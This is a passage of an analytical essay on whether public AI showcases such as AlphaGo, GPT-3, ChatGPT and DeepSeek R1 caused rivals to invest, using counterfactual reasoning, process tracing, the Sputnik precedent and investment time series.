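# Did Public AI Demonstrations Cause Rivals to Invest? The Evidence and the Counterfactual Problem

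## The showcases, the spending that followed, and the causal claim

A showcase is a public demonstration that a developer stages or releases to show what its artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. Journalists, officials and executives often credit showcases with prompting spending by rivals, meaning companies or governments that compete with the demonstrator or believe they do. But rivals might have spent the money anyway, and nobody can observe the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the showcase.

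Six showcases come up repeatedly. The first four below predate ChatGPT. Better data is available for the last two, ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1.

- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go, in Seoul before a huge online audience.
- May 2017: AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, with Chinese officials in the hall, according to Fortune's *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master in the Ancient Game* (2017).
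- August 2017: the research laboratory OpenAI put a bot for the video game Dota 2 on the main stage of The International, a tournament that, by Entrepreneur's account, draws 20,000 fans, and the bot beat a former world champion.
- May to July 2020: OpenAI described GPT-3, a program that writes text, in a research paper, and then gave selected companies and researchers access to it.
- November 2022: OpenAI opened ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, to the general public as a free "research preview", as OpenAI (2022) put it.
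- January 2025: the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that DeepSeek (2025) presented as the equal of OpenAI's o1, under a licence that lets anyone copy it and sell products built on it.

### What the audiences saw

Go is a contest for territory on a grid, with about 10^170 possible positions, too many for a computer to search one by one. AlphaGo combined a search program with two neural networks, one that proposed moves and one that predicted the winner from a given position. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. DeepMind kept the result private until January 2016, about six weeks before the match that made AlphaGo famous, so specialists knew before that match that the program could beat a professional.

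The Seoul match ran from 9 to 15 March 2016 and ended 4–1, with Lee winning the fourth game. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, more than 200 million people watched worldwide. For China alone, Google gave a figure of 60 million online viewers, which Joe Mcdonald (2017) reported for the Associated Press in *China blocks online broadcast of computer go match*. The investor Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote of more than 280 million Chinese viewers in a passage on the Asia Society's website. His figure for China exceeds Google's worldwide total, so the two counts cannot be measuring the same thing.

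Ke Jie lost all three of his games, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Google DeepMind (2017) had announced the event as a collaboration with the China Go Association and the Chinese government, but censors blocked the online broadcast inside China. Mcdonald found no television coverage and only brief newspaper reports, none of which mentioned Google. Most of the public therefore could not watch, while some of the people who might influence a budget watched from the room. After the third game, DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Silver (2017) announced in *AlphaGo's next move* that AlphaGo would play no more matches.

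The Dota 2 demonstration was narrower than it may have looked to spectators. A full game has two teams of five, but OpenAI's *Dota 2* (2017) describes a bot that played one opponent at a time. The bot learned by playing against itself. According to the timeline in OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017), an amateur tester was still improving faster than the bot in early May, but by 11 August it had beaten the professional Danylo "Dendi" Ishutin 2–0. Visitors to the same tournament played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found several ways to beat it.

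GPT-3 became public in stages between May and July 2020. The paper appeared in May. Tech Brew's *GPT-3 Generates Hype in Closed Beta* (2020) gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), 117 times as many as its predecessor had. On 11 June, OpenAI (2020) announced a private test for approved users, including Algolia, Quizlet and Reddit. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good* reported at the time that most of the excitement on social media came in July, when more people got access. Researchers at competing laboratories could have read the paper two months earlier, so rivals may have reacted before the July excitement.

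### The claim and why it matters

The usual claim is that a showcase made rivals spend, and it usually comes with a comparison to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose 1957 launch alarmed the United States into a burst of spending on science and space. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), the security analyst Gregory Allen argued that Americans learned from Sputnik that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He argued that China learned the same two things about AI from the Seoul match, and that "only a year later" its government published a national AI strategy. CNAS's *China and the US are battling* (2017), an article on the Washington think tank's site, also called AlphaGo a second Sputnik, and Lee used the phrase in his book *AI Superpowers*, in an excerpt that the Canadian broadcaster TVO carries.

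People tell the same story about other showcases. South Korea's president credited the "AlphaGo shock" when she announced a fund of roughly $860 million, according to Gizmodo's *South Korea Will Try to Save Itself From the Inevitable Robot Takeover*. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* said ChatGPT "set off a frenzy of hype and investment". A syndicated column in The Manila Times, *A Sputnik moment for AI?* (2025), noted that some commentators called the release of R1 another Sputnik moment, this time for the United States. CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* rejected the label because the AI race is continuous and step-by-step, unlike the launch of a first satellite. Demonstrators sometimes make large claims for their own showcases. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, called the Seoul match the one "that sparked the modern AI revolution", though he was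 chiefly referring to the science that followed, not rivals' budgets.

Much of the interest in the claim comes from people who worry about a race. If publicity draws in competitors, a developer that publicises a capability bears some responsibility for the faster and perhaps less careful competition that results. OpenAI studied this possibility before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company described hiring forecasters with good track records to predict how the timing and publicity of the launch would affect acceleration risk, the danger that racing would erode safety standards and bring advanced AI sooner. The forecasters expected that delaying the launch by a further six months and publicising it less than GPT-3's would both reduce the risk. OpenAI added that recent releases had shown that keeping quiet can have limited effect, particularly when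 a new capability is easy for people to try.

Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, had an early version of its chatbot Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT, but did not release it for fear of setting off an arms race, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast, according to NDTV. TIME observed that a race began anyway and that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine he suspected he had been right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut". His uncertainty is reasonable, because the effect of holding back depends on how soon another developer would have shown the same thing.

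### Four questions inside one claim

"The showcase made rivals spend" can mean at least four things.

*Did rivals spend more in total?* Money that they would never have spent without the showcase is additional spending.

A showcase may lead a company to spend sooner without spending more in total. Suppose a company plans to buy $100 million of computer chips in each of three years. After a showcase, it buys $200 million in the first year, $100 million in the second and none in the third. First-year spending is twice what it planned, but the three-year total is still $300 million. If it had still bought $100 million in the third year, the showcase would have added $100 million. An observer at the end of the first year cannot tell the two cases apart, because the company has spent $200 million in both.

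Public demonstrations might lead a laboratory to move money between kinds of AI without spending more overall. If it shifts staff and chips from image recognition to language models, its spending on language models jumps while its total stays flat. Whether its investment rose then depends on which of the two we count.

Rivals may only have announced new investment. A government can publish a large figure without adding anything to the budget, for instance by grouping existing programmes under a new name.

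People easily move from one of these to another, as an early 2023 argument about ChatGPT shows. It began in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a forum post about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind ChatGPT. One participant guessed that ChatGPT was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI research, because it provoked a contest between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. The reply was that ChatGPT had exposed a gap between what language models could do and what people thought they could do, and that this gap would have closed "sooner or later", probably when GPT-4 was released. On that view, it was a mistake to count the $10 billion as a counterfactual effect, because much of the reaction would have come within months anyway.

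The two sides disagreed less than it first seemed. The first participant put all AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, including large technology companies' internal spending. Ten billion dollars is 2–5 percent of that, a share the second participant was "probably happy to agree" to. The second participant then estimated that a 2–5 percent rise in total investment might bring artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across the board) one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. Taking everything into account, they estimated that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Both participants offered their figures as guesses, but the estimates illustrate how a large sum of money can correspond to a small change in timing.

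In the *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thread, the participant who had proposed the $10 billion thought that each dollar of it would speed up general AI perhaps three to five times as much as an average dollar of AI investment, since more of it would go directly to that goal. If so, a shift between kinds of AI could matter more than a rise in total spending. Another comment addressed the argument that an effect hardly counts if somebody else would have produced it eventually. It replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main kind of effect anything has in science and engineering. Bringing spending forward is a real effect, though a smaller one than adding to it.

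### What counts as spending

Governments spend through budgets for research grants, subsidies and new institutes. Start-ups receive venture funding, which investors pay in exchange for shares. Large companies report capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Computing power needs its own measure because a laboratory can receive it without a cash payment, and because its price falls over time, so a flat budget buys more each year. Hiring is harder to see from outside, but a new office can be a sign of it. For example, the Chinese company Tencent set up an AI laboratory in Seattle in May 2017, according to Quartz.

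These categories overlap. Before GPT-3 appeared, Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI and was also providing it with a supercomputer and cloud services, according to Tech Brew. Someone adding up the industry's spending could count the same money as Microsoft's investment, again as OpenAI's computing bill, and a third time as capital expenditure on the machines. Which spending the total includes matters just as much. The $10 billion in the ChatGPT argument looked modest beside a total that included Google's and Microsoft's internal spending, but it would have been 10 percent of the roughly $100 billion that the same participant assigned to new companies and organisations.

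Carew, Cooper and Banerjee reported for Reuters that the chipmaker Nvidia lost $592.7 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, when investors reacted to DeepSeek. That figure measures a change in what shareholders thought the company was worth, not money that rivals spent or saved.

### Announced, committed and spent

Reports of rivals' reactions often quote the sum announced rather than the sum committed or spent. Money is announced when a minister or an executive names a figure in public, committed when someone is bound to pay because a legislature has voted the funds or a company has signed a contract, and spent when it is paid out. Years can pass between announcement and spending, and the sum can shrink, grow or change purpose in that time.

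Officials can draft a speech within days of a match but can rarely design a programme that fast, so a pledge that looks like a response to the match may have been planned earlier. Announced totals may also cover several years or include money that the government expects companies to contribute. The $150 billion in Quartz's report on China's plan was the value of the AI industry that the government hoped to create, not a spending commitment. In the autumn of 2017, Allen noted that Beijing had yet to announce how much it would spend.

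Corporate figures need the same care. The column in The Manila Times quoted a Goldman Sachs estimate that large technology firms, other corporations and utilities were "set to spend" around $1 trillion on AI infrastructure in the coming years. That forecast covered plans at every stage, from intentions to signed contracts. If R1 had led companies to change those plans, the change would have appeared in their published accounts only quarter by quarter.

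### The kinds of evidence

No single source answers all four questions. Data on spending over time give the closest estimate of the total, but they don't show why rivals invested. Emails can show a rival's motive, but not whether it would have invested anyway.

| Evidence | What it can observe | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Which traces each explanation ought to leave | Supplies no data of its own |
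| Series of investment and computing power | Whether the total rose, and when | Cannot separate the showcase from other causes at work in the same months |
| Comparison groups and share prices | Whether rivals exposed to the showcase changed more than others; what investors expected | Almost everyone in the industry hears of a famous showcase |
| Government records | What officials had drafted or budgeted, and on what date | Private motives, and later changes to the money |
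| Company emails, testimony and recollections | The reasons that decision-makers gave | People may misremember, or have an interest in the story |
| Researchers' estimates | How long informed people think rivals would otherwise have taken | Rests on judgement about a world that nobody saw |

A budget request made before a showcase shows how much a rival already planned to spend. Comparing it with the final budget can show whether the amount grew, the schedule moved up, or only the program's title changed.

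## What would have happened otherwise: the rival explanations and how to test them

Rivals' spending can rise after a demonstration for several reasons besides the demonstration, and more than one can apply in the same case. Each explanation should leave different evidence in budgets, drafts and private papers, so these records can help a researcher tell the explanations apart.

### Five other explanations

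A *common cause* is a third factor that produces both the showcase and the rivals' spending. If chips become much cheaper, for example, one laboratory can train a system worth showing to the public, and its competitors can afford projects that cost too much the year before. Their spending may come after the showcase without being caused by it. If this explanation is right, spending should start to climb when chip prices fall, even if the showcase is still months away. It should also climb among companies that use the same chips for unrelated work.

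*Confirmation* occurs when a showcase matches what rivals already suspected. A competitor's engineers, for example, could have drawn their conclusions from AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui before the Seoul match began. To test for this, researchers can look for a forecast or budget, written before the showcase, that already assumed roughly the result shown. The rival should also have changed its plans very little afterwards.

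Sometimes officials or executives use a showcase as a *pretext* to win approval for spending they already wanted. If so, there should be an older draft with much the same programmes, and the showcase should appear only in a new title or introduction. In private papers, they may discuss the showcase more as an opportunity than as news. The showcase still led to additional spending if a finance ministry would otherwise have refused the money, even though the advocates already wanted it. If the ministry was about to agree anyway, the showcase changed only how the spending was presented. To distinguish these cases, the researcher needs to know how the ministry responded the last time the advocates asked for the money.

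*Pre-emption* occurs when a showcase causes the spending, but a substitute would have caused it a little later. If two people throw stones at a window, the first stone breaks it, but the second would have broken it a moment later. Evidence of pre-emption would be a second developer that already had a working system and a release date before the first showcase. Multiple discovery, in which separate teams reach the same result at about the same time, makes such a substitute more likely. The showcase then brought the spending forward by the interval between it and the substitute, provided that the substitute would have alarmed the same rivals.

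The remaining explanation is *selection*, meaning that people remember the showcases that preceded a jump in rivals' budgets and forget the rest. Suppose that laboratories stage 40 showcases, and that rivals' budgets jump in one year out of four for unrelated reasons. About ten showcases will precede a jump by chance. If people remember only those ten, showcases will seem to work every time. A researcher can test for this by listing the showcases before looking at any spending, then comparing them with placebo dates, on which nothing relevant happened. If selection explains the pattern, budgets will jump as often after the placebo dates as after the showcases. Marginal Revolution's *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment* discussed why the two events turned out differently. Comparisons like this help because they include DeepSeek R1 regardless of what rivals did next.

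### A model of confirmation

A simple model can help distinguish showcases that change a rival's decision from those that only make the rival more confident. Suppose a rival invests in a technology if it thinks the probability that the technology works is above 0.5. It then watches a successful showcase. Success is four times more likely if the technology works than if it does not, so under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the rival multiplies its odds that the technology works by four. If the probability it assigned before the showcase (its prior) was *p*, the probability afterwards is 4*p* / (1 + 3*p*).

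| Prior | Odds before | Odds after | Belief after | Without the showcase | With the showcase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 0.31 | Does not invest | Does not invest |
| 0.3 | 3 to 7 | 12 to 7 | 0.63 | Does not invest | Invests |
| 0.6 | 6 to 4 | 24 to 4 | 0.86 | Invests | Invests |

All three rivals become much more confident, but only the one that started at 0.3 changes its decision. In general, this showcase changes the decision of rivals with priors between 0.2 and 0.5. A rival with a lower prior stays below 0.5 even after its odds increase fourfold, and a rival with a higher prior was already investing.

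The rival that started at 0.6 is the most likely to mislead an observer. It could truthfully say that the showcase impressed it, and its accounts would show AI spending in the following months. Among 100 rivals with priors spread evenly from 0 to 1, 50 were already investing, 30 start because of the showcase, and 20 still stay out. Anyone who credited the showcase with all 80 investors would overstate its effect by a factor of nearly three. If all 100 priors were above 0.5, the showcase would have added no investors.

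The range also depends on how surprising the success is. If a success is *L* times as likely when the technology works as when it doesn't, the lower limit is 1 / (1 + *L*). A specialist who has already studied an earlier win learns less from the next one. If the second success is only 1.5 times as likely when the technology works, it changes the decisions only of specialists with priors between 0.4 and 0.5. The same event could still shock a minister who had never heard of the first win.

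In the model, investment is a yes-or-no choice, which leaves out part of the effect. A company might spend $10 million when it is 60 percent sure and $50 million when it is 86 percent sure. A showcase can therefore raise the spending of rivals that were already investing.

### Why "they already suspected it" does not settle the matter

A showcase can cause a rival company to invest even when its experts already suspected the result, if someone else controls the money. People who argue that the experts' suspicion rules out an effect overlook this. Suppose the research director gives the result a probability of 0.7, but the board, which has to approve the budget, gives it 0.3, so the company does not invest. After the showcase, the director's probability rises to 0.90 and the board's to 0.63, and the board approves. The director's emails would show only that the showcase confirmed an existing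 suspicion, even though it caused the investment. The same can happen with a minister who doubts the government's scientists, or with investors who doubt a founder.

A showcase can also lead rivals to invest by changing what they expect of one another. Suppose that, for each of two companies, investing now costs $10 million more than waiting, but waiting loses $30 million in sales if the other moves first. Investing now is worthwhile if the chance that the other will move is above one third. Before the showcase, each company puts that chance at 20%, so both wait. Then both watch the same broadcast, each knows that the other watched, and their estimates rise to 50%. Both now invest, although neither has changed its mind about the technology. Private demonstrations might not have had this effect, since neither company would have known what the other had seen.

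The argument therefore works only if the people who approved the money shared the suspicion and already expected their competitors to act on it.

### What spending brought forward looks like

In a fast-growing field, a small change in timing can look like a large change in spending. Suppose rivals' spending doubles every year, and a showcase leads them to start every project six months sooner. At any given date, they would spend what they would otherwise have spent six months later. That is about 41 percent more (2^0.5 ≈ 1.41) than they would have spent at that date without the showcase, even though the showcase created no new projects.

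In general, shifting spending earlier by a time *d* multiplies its level at a given date by 2^(*d*/*T*), where *T* is the doubling time. If spending doubles every two years, a six-month shift raises it by only 19 percent. If it grows by 5 percent a year, the same shift raises it by about 2.5 percent, which would be hard to see in most budgets. A large jump in AI spending may therefore reflect how fast the field was already growing.

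The next table compares that shift with a showcase that adds 41 percent in new projects. Without the showcase, spending starts at $100 million a year, doubles annually and levels off at $800 million.

| Years after the showcase | No showcase | Brought forward six months | 41 percent additional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 141 | 141 |
| 1 | 200 | 283 | 283 |
| 2 | 400 | 566 | 566 |
| 3 | 800 | 800 | 1,131 |
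| 4 | 800 | 800 | 1,131 |

The two cases produce identical spending totals for two years, so no statistical method could separate them using the totals alone. The totals diverge only when growth slows. While spending is still doubling, a researcher needs other evidence, such as whether the rivals had already listed the projects and given them start dates.

### Process tracing

Process tracing uses dated lists of that kind to test a causal claim within one case, by looking for the evidence we would expect if each explanation were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out four tests, adapted from a scheme by the political scientist Andrew Bennett, which built on Stephen Van Evera's categories.

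A *hoop test* checks a condition that a claim must meet to stay under consideration. Failing the test nearly rules the claim out, but passing does not prove it. For example, a showcase can have caused a government's investment only if the government learned of it before committing the money. If the government signed the contracts a month before the showcase, the showcase did not cause them. Contracts signed a month after it would be consistent with the claim, but also with most of the rival explanations.

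A *smoking-gun test* uses evidence that strongly supports a claim if found but weakens it only a little if absent. A suspect standing over the body with a smoking gun is probably guilty, but a suspect without one may be guilty too. Suppose a board rejects a project in February, approves it in April, and records in its confidential minutes that the showcase was the reason. Those minutes would be strong evidence that the showcase changed the board's decision, but few boards keep such frank records, so their absence would count only slightly against the claim.

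The weakest of Collier's tests is the *straw in the wind*, which shifts belief slightly. A minister's speech that mentions a showcase is an example, because a minister using the showcase as a pretext would give the same speech. The strongest is the *doubly decisive* test, which confirms one explanation and eliminates the rest. Collier noted that a single piece of evidence rarely does this in social science, though several together may.

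Bennett observed in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the tests draw informally on Bayesian logic. The calculation for the rival's belief about a technology therefore also works for a researcher's belief about a causal claim. In the table, the researcher starts by giving the claim a probability of 0.5, and the probabilities in the second and third columns are invented for illustration.

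| Test | Chance of the evidence if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Belief if the evidence turns up | Belief if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The hard part is deciding which row a piece of evidence belongs in. Collier illustrated this with a Sherlock Holmes story in which a timid man is suspected of a savage killing. If timid men never kill savagely, the case against him fails a hoop test and he is cleared, but if they seldom do, his timidity only raises a doubt. Likewise, when a programme appears in a budget printed three days after a showcase, the claim that the showcase caused it fails a hoop test only if ministers in that country cannot insert a line at the last moment.

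In a 2019 addendum, Collier endorsed the political scientist Sherry Zaks's point that rival explanations can be true at the same time. Cheaper chips might account for half of a rise in spending and a showcase for the other half. In that case, researchers who ruled out the showcase as a pretext still wouldn't know how much of the rise it had caused.

### Sputnik and American spending

Writers who call AlphaGo's victory a Sputnik moment assume that Sputnik itself caused American spending. The Soviet Union launched the satellite on 4 October 1957, and President Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act on 2 September 1958. The act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships, language teaching and school counselling. Historians have studied it closely enough that the tests can be applied to it.

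The claim that Sputnik gave Washington the idea of spending federal money on education fails a hoop test, because the idea was much older. *The Cold War, Technology and the American University* (Douglass, 1999) counts some 50 bills for student loans or scholarships in 1956 alone, all of which failed. Carl Elliott, who wrote the House version of the 1958 act, had hoped to create scholarships since entering Congress after the 1948 election, according to a member of his staff interviewed by WHYY for *Why Sputnik's signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*. The comparison with Soviet schools was also familiar before Sputnik. *Education in Crisis*, an exhibit by Bryn Mawr College, includes a magazine article from November 1956 titled "The Coming International Brains Race".

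The Eisenhower administration was also changing its plans before the launch. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), Marion Folsom, the secretary responsible for education, later recalled that he and the president had expected Congress to block their school-building bill and had decided to focus on mathematics and science instead. Sputnik was in orbit by the time Folsom brought the plan to the Cabinet, and this gave the plan added impetus. Folsom was recalling events in which he had a stake, so a dated draft from the summer of 1957 would be better evidence.

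The evidence is much stronger for a different claim, that Sputnik got the act through Congress. The Senate had passed education bills in each of the three previous Congresses, and all of them had failed in the House, according to a Senate history page that STS Infrastructures quotes. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, said in an interview for the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983) that opponents raised the fear of communist teaching, the racial segregation of schools, or aid to religious schools, whichever suited the moment. After the launch, McClure sent the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, a memorandum presenting Sputnik as the opportunity they needed. McClure also claimed to have invented the act's "God-awful title", which he suggested made it hard to attack.

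That is a pretext as defined above, and a participant openly described it as one. The account is also close to a smoking gun for the claim that Sputnik caused the act to pass, because it includes both the earlier obstacle and the way around it. However, McClure was proud of his part, and someone else also claimed credit for the title. In *The NDEA and American Education*, Davis (2011) recalled a conversation in which former senator Ralph Yarborough said he had suggested adding "National Defense" to it. The two men still agreed about why the title worked.

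It is harder to establish how much of the act came from earlier proposals. The Senate's introduction to the interview, *Stewart E. McClure*, states that the clerk proposed repackaging a bill already under consideration. In the interview, McClure told the Senate Historical Office that the staff spent weeks collecting suggestions from scientific societies, language teachers and others, and had a bill by January. His account is more detailed, and it suggests that the bill was new but made largely of things various groups already wanted.

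The act's contents also suggest that it was not created from nothing in response to alarm about Soviet rockets, since we would then expect more science in it. Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981) was the main account of the bargaining for nearly 30 years, according to Davis's review of Wayne Urban's later history, *More Than Science and Sputnik* (2010). In Davis's summary, Urban concluded that the act did not focus on science and had little effect on science teaching in schools. The well-known new science courses of the period came from a separate agency, the National Science Foundation. Douglass put more weight on the act's money for science and mathematics, so historians do not fully agree on this point.

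Davis accepted Urban's account of the contents but still held that the reaction to Sputnik made the act possible. He also recalled the Murray–Metcalf bill, which was before Congress in the summer of 1958 and offered money for teachers' salaries and school buildings. It had the backing of the main teachers' association but no defence label, and it never reached the floor of either house. This suggests that alarm about Sputnik helped an education bill only if its sponsors could present it as defence, though the comparison is imperfect because the successful bill was also narrower and closer to earlier laws.

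An event can lead a government to spend more even when its leaders expected it, as US defence spending after Sputnik shows. The launch stunned the public and the press but not the policy and intelligence communities, according to the CIA's *Sputnik* (2017). Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, found that the administration knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. Photographs from secret U-2 spy flights had also persuaded Eisenhower that the Soviet lead in missiles was a few months at most. He told reporters that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He still accepted a defence increase of about $2 billion that he thought unnecessary, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, because he could not reveal the flights that would have reassured Congress and the public.

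That pressure also had sources other than Sputnik. In April 1957, six months before the launch, Eisenhower had appointed a panel to study civil defence. The panel reported to the National Security Council in November and called for an extra $3–5 billion a year, so some demand for more money would have come that autumn even without Sputnik. Missile spending had also been rising, from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957. Much of that spending was a response to the same contest in rocketry that produced Sputnik, so the contest was a common cause of both.

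Research budgets were also rising before Sputnik's launch. Douglass reported that federal spending on research and development rose from $2.7 billion in 1955, two years before the launch, to more than $15 billion in 1965. Federal research contracts with universities grew from $169 million in 1955 to $229 million by early 1957, or roughly 16 percent a year. Douglass judged that Sputnik did not revolutionise the pattern but gave it "a tremendous spark".

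The National Science Foundation's budget grew much more abruptly. It tripled right after Sputnik, according to Natural History's *Fellow Traveler*, while growth of 16 percent a year would have taken more than seven years to triple it. The foundation's budget need not have followed the same path as university contracts, but a jump that large is hard to attribute to the earlier trend. Of the spending increases that followed Sputnik, this is among the strongest candidates for a real effect, at least on timing.

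The size of Sputnik's effect also depends on what we compare it with. If the October rocket had failed, the Soviet Union might have caused the same alarm a few weeks later, since it had a second satellite in orbit by 7 November. Sputnik would then account for only a few weeks' difference in timing. Another possibility is that the United States launched first. In September 1956 an American army rocket flew high enough to launch a satellite, and a senior defence official later told Eisenhower that the army could have put one into orbit a year or more before Sputnik. If it had, Hill's committee might have had no alarm to use, and its bill might have failed in the House like the others.

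## Investment and computing-power series: can a break be seen?

If a public demonstration made rivals spend more, total spending afterwards should be above the earlier trend. Interrupted time-series analysis is the usual way to look for such a difference, but it is poorly suited to AI spending, and the best-known figures for 2016 and 2017 depend heavily on who collected them and when.

### How the method works

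The analyst first fits a trend to the years before the event. AI spending tends to grow by a percentage each year, so it makes sense to fit the trend to the logarithm of spending, because steady percentage growth then forms a straight line. The analyst extends that line past the event, which gives an estimate of the counterfactual, and measures how far actual spending departs from it. Written as one equation:

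log(spending in year *t*) = *a* + *b*·*t* + *c*·*D* + *d*·(*t* − *T*)·*D* + error

*T* is the year of the event, and *D* is 0 before that year and 1 from then on. The term *b* is the earlier growth rate, *c* is any jump in the level of spending, and *d* is any change in the growth rate afterwards.

The last step is to repeat the procedure at placebo dates. A 20 percent gap after a showcase is weak evidence of an effect if the same procedure produces gaps that large in years with no showcase.

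Even a gap much larger than the placebo gaps shows only that something changed around that time. In 2016, for example, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, and late that year the Obama administration published three reports on AI. Jeffrey Ding, an Oxford researcher on Chinese AI policy, said in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* (2019) that Chinese web searches for "artificial intelligence" spiked after the match and again after the American reports. An annual total for 2016 or 2017 would combine the reactions to both.

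### Global investment before and after the Seoul match

The longest convenient series is in the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). It gives worldwide corporate investment in AI from 2013, combining private investment, mergers and acquisitions, minority stakes and public share offerings. A straight line through the logarithms of the totals for 2013–2015 implies growth of 32 percent a year. The table extends that line to 2018.

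| Year | Actual total ($ billion) | Earlier trend ($ billion) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 14.6 | | |
| 2014 | 19.0 | | |
| 2015 | 25.4 | | |
| 2016 | 33.8 | 33.5 | +1% |
| 2017 | 53.7 | 44.2 | +21% |
| 2018 | 79.6 | 58.4 | +36% |

Investment in 2016 was almost exactly on trend. It rose above trend in 2017 and further above it in 2018, which would fit a delayed response to AlphaGo, since investors and companies need months to agree a deal.

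However, three years are very few to fit a trend to. A line has a level and a slope, so fitting one to three points leaves only one degree of freedom for estimating how far spending normally strays from its trend. To give a better idea, the next table repeats the calculation for other starting years, or placebo dates, each time fitting the trend to the three years before.

| First projected year | Gap in that year | Gap a year later |
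|---|---|---|
| 2016 (AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol) | +1% | +21% |
| 2018 | +5% | −6% |
| 2019 | −16% | +17% |
| 2020 | +52% | +78% |
| 2021 | +6% | −55% |

The 21 percent gap after AlphaGo is well within the range of the other gaps. Those gaps are imperfect placebos, because a lasting effect of AlphaGo would also alter the later trends, and GPT-3 came out in 2020. But GPT-3 is unlikely to explain that year's jump. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2021* (2021) linked the jump to mergers and acquisitions, which rose by 121.7 percent as the pandemic pushed struggling firms to sell to larger ones. The deals it named included the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment.

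The series therefore gives no good evidence that AlphaGo raised investment. It is also too erratic to rule out an effect of 20 percent, which in 2017 would have been around $9 billion.

### How a six-month acceleration disappears

Some of the effects we are looking for are smaller than that. At 32 percent annual growth, bringing every project forward by six months raises spending at a given date by about 15 percent, compared with the 41 percent calculated earlier for spending that doubles each year. Five of the eight placebo gaps are larger than 15 percent in either direction. Taken at face value, the 2017 gap would be equivalent to bringing all investment forward by about eight months.

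Annual totals can also hide an acceleration completely. Suppose a laboratory plans to spend $10 million in each of the first three quarters of 2016 and $70 million in the fourth, when it will buy a large batch of chips. After watching AlphaGo win in March, it moves the purchase to the second quarter.

| Spending in 2016 ($ million) | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 10 | 10 | 10 | 70 | 100 |
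| After the match | 10 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 100 |

The match brought the purchase forward by six months without changing the annual total. Quarterly data would show the shift in timing, but the main investment series for 2016 are annual.

### The same year in different editions

The apparent leap in investment in the year after AlphaGo was largely a product of older data. The 2021 edition of Stanford HAI's AI Index put worldwide corporate investment at $17.7 billion in 2016 and about $44 billion in 2017, an increase of roughly 150 percent, followed by almost no growth in 2018. In the 2026 edition, investment rises 59 percent from 2016 to 2017 and continues to climb steeply.

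The estimate for 2020 changed even more, from $67.9 billion in the 2021 edition to $202.5 billion in Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) and $221.9 billion in the 2026 edition. The 2024 edition explains that Quid, the data supplier, keeps adding companies to its database, which can raise the figures for particular years. The rules for including start-ups changed too. The 2021 edition counted those that had received more than $400,000 over the previous ten years, while later editions require more than $1.5 million since 2013.

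Several series also start too late to be useful. The 2021 edition begins in 2015, so it covers only one full year before the match. Another series, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts in 2016 in Our World in Data's *Private investment in artificial intelligence* (2026), so it has no earlier trend to extend.

The investment series also depends on which companies count as AI companies. According to Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026), the source behind the Stanford private-investment figures identifies AI companies by keywords and industry tags and may misclassify some. Companies have good reason to use those keywords when AI is in the news. Suppose a firm that has sold "data analytics" since 2012 starts calling the same product "artificial intelligence" in 2016. Its next funding round may then appear as AI investment,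 even if investors would have given it the same money under the old name. A demonstration could therefore produce a break in the series by changing only how firms describe themselves.

Our World in Data also notes that the private-investment series excludes companies' internal research, their capital expenditure, public money, and all investment in companies listed on a stock exchange. This is a serious gap because the rivals most likely to have reacted to AlphaGo include governments and large listed companies such as Baidu and Tencent. The series mostly measures how investors reacted and omits what these rivals spent on their own AI work.

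### Chinese investment

Claims that AlphaGo had an effect most often concern China, where investment did grow quickly in this period. Citing other research, Ding (2018) reported in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that more money went into Chinese AI in 2014–2016 than in all earlier years combined. He presented this as a promising sign for the industry, not as evidence about AlphaGo.

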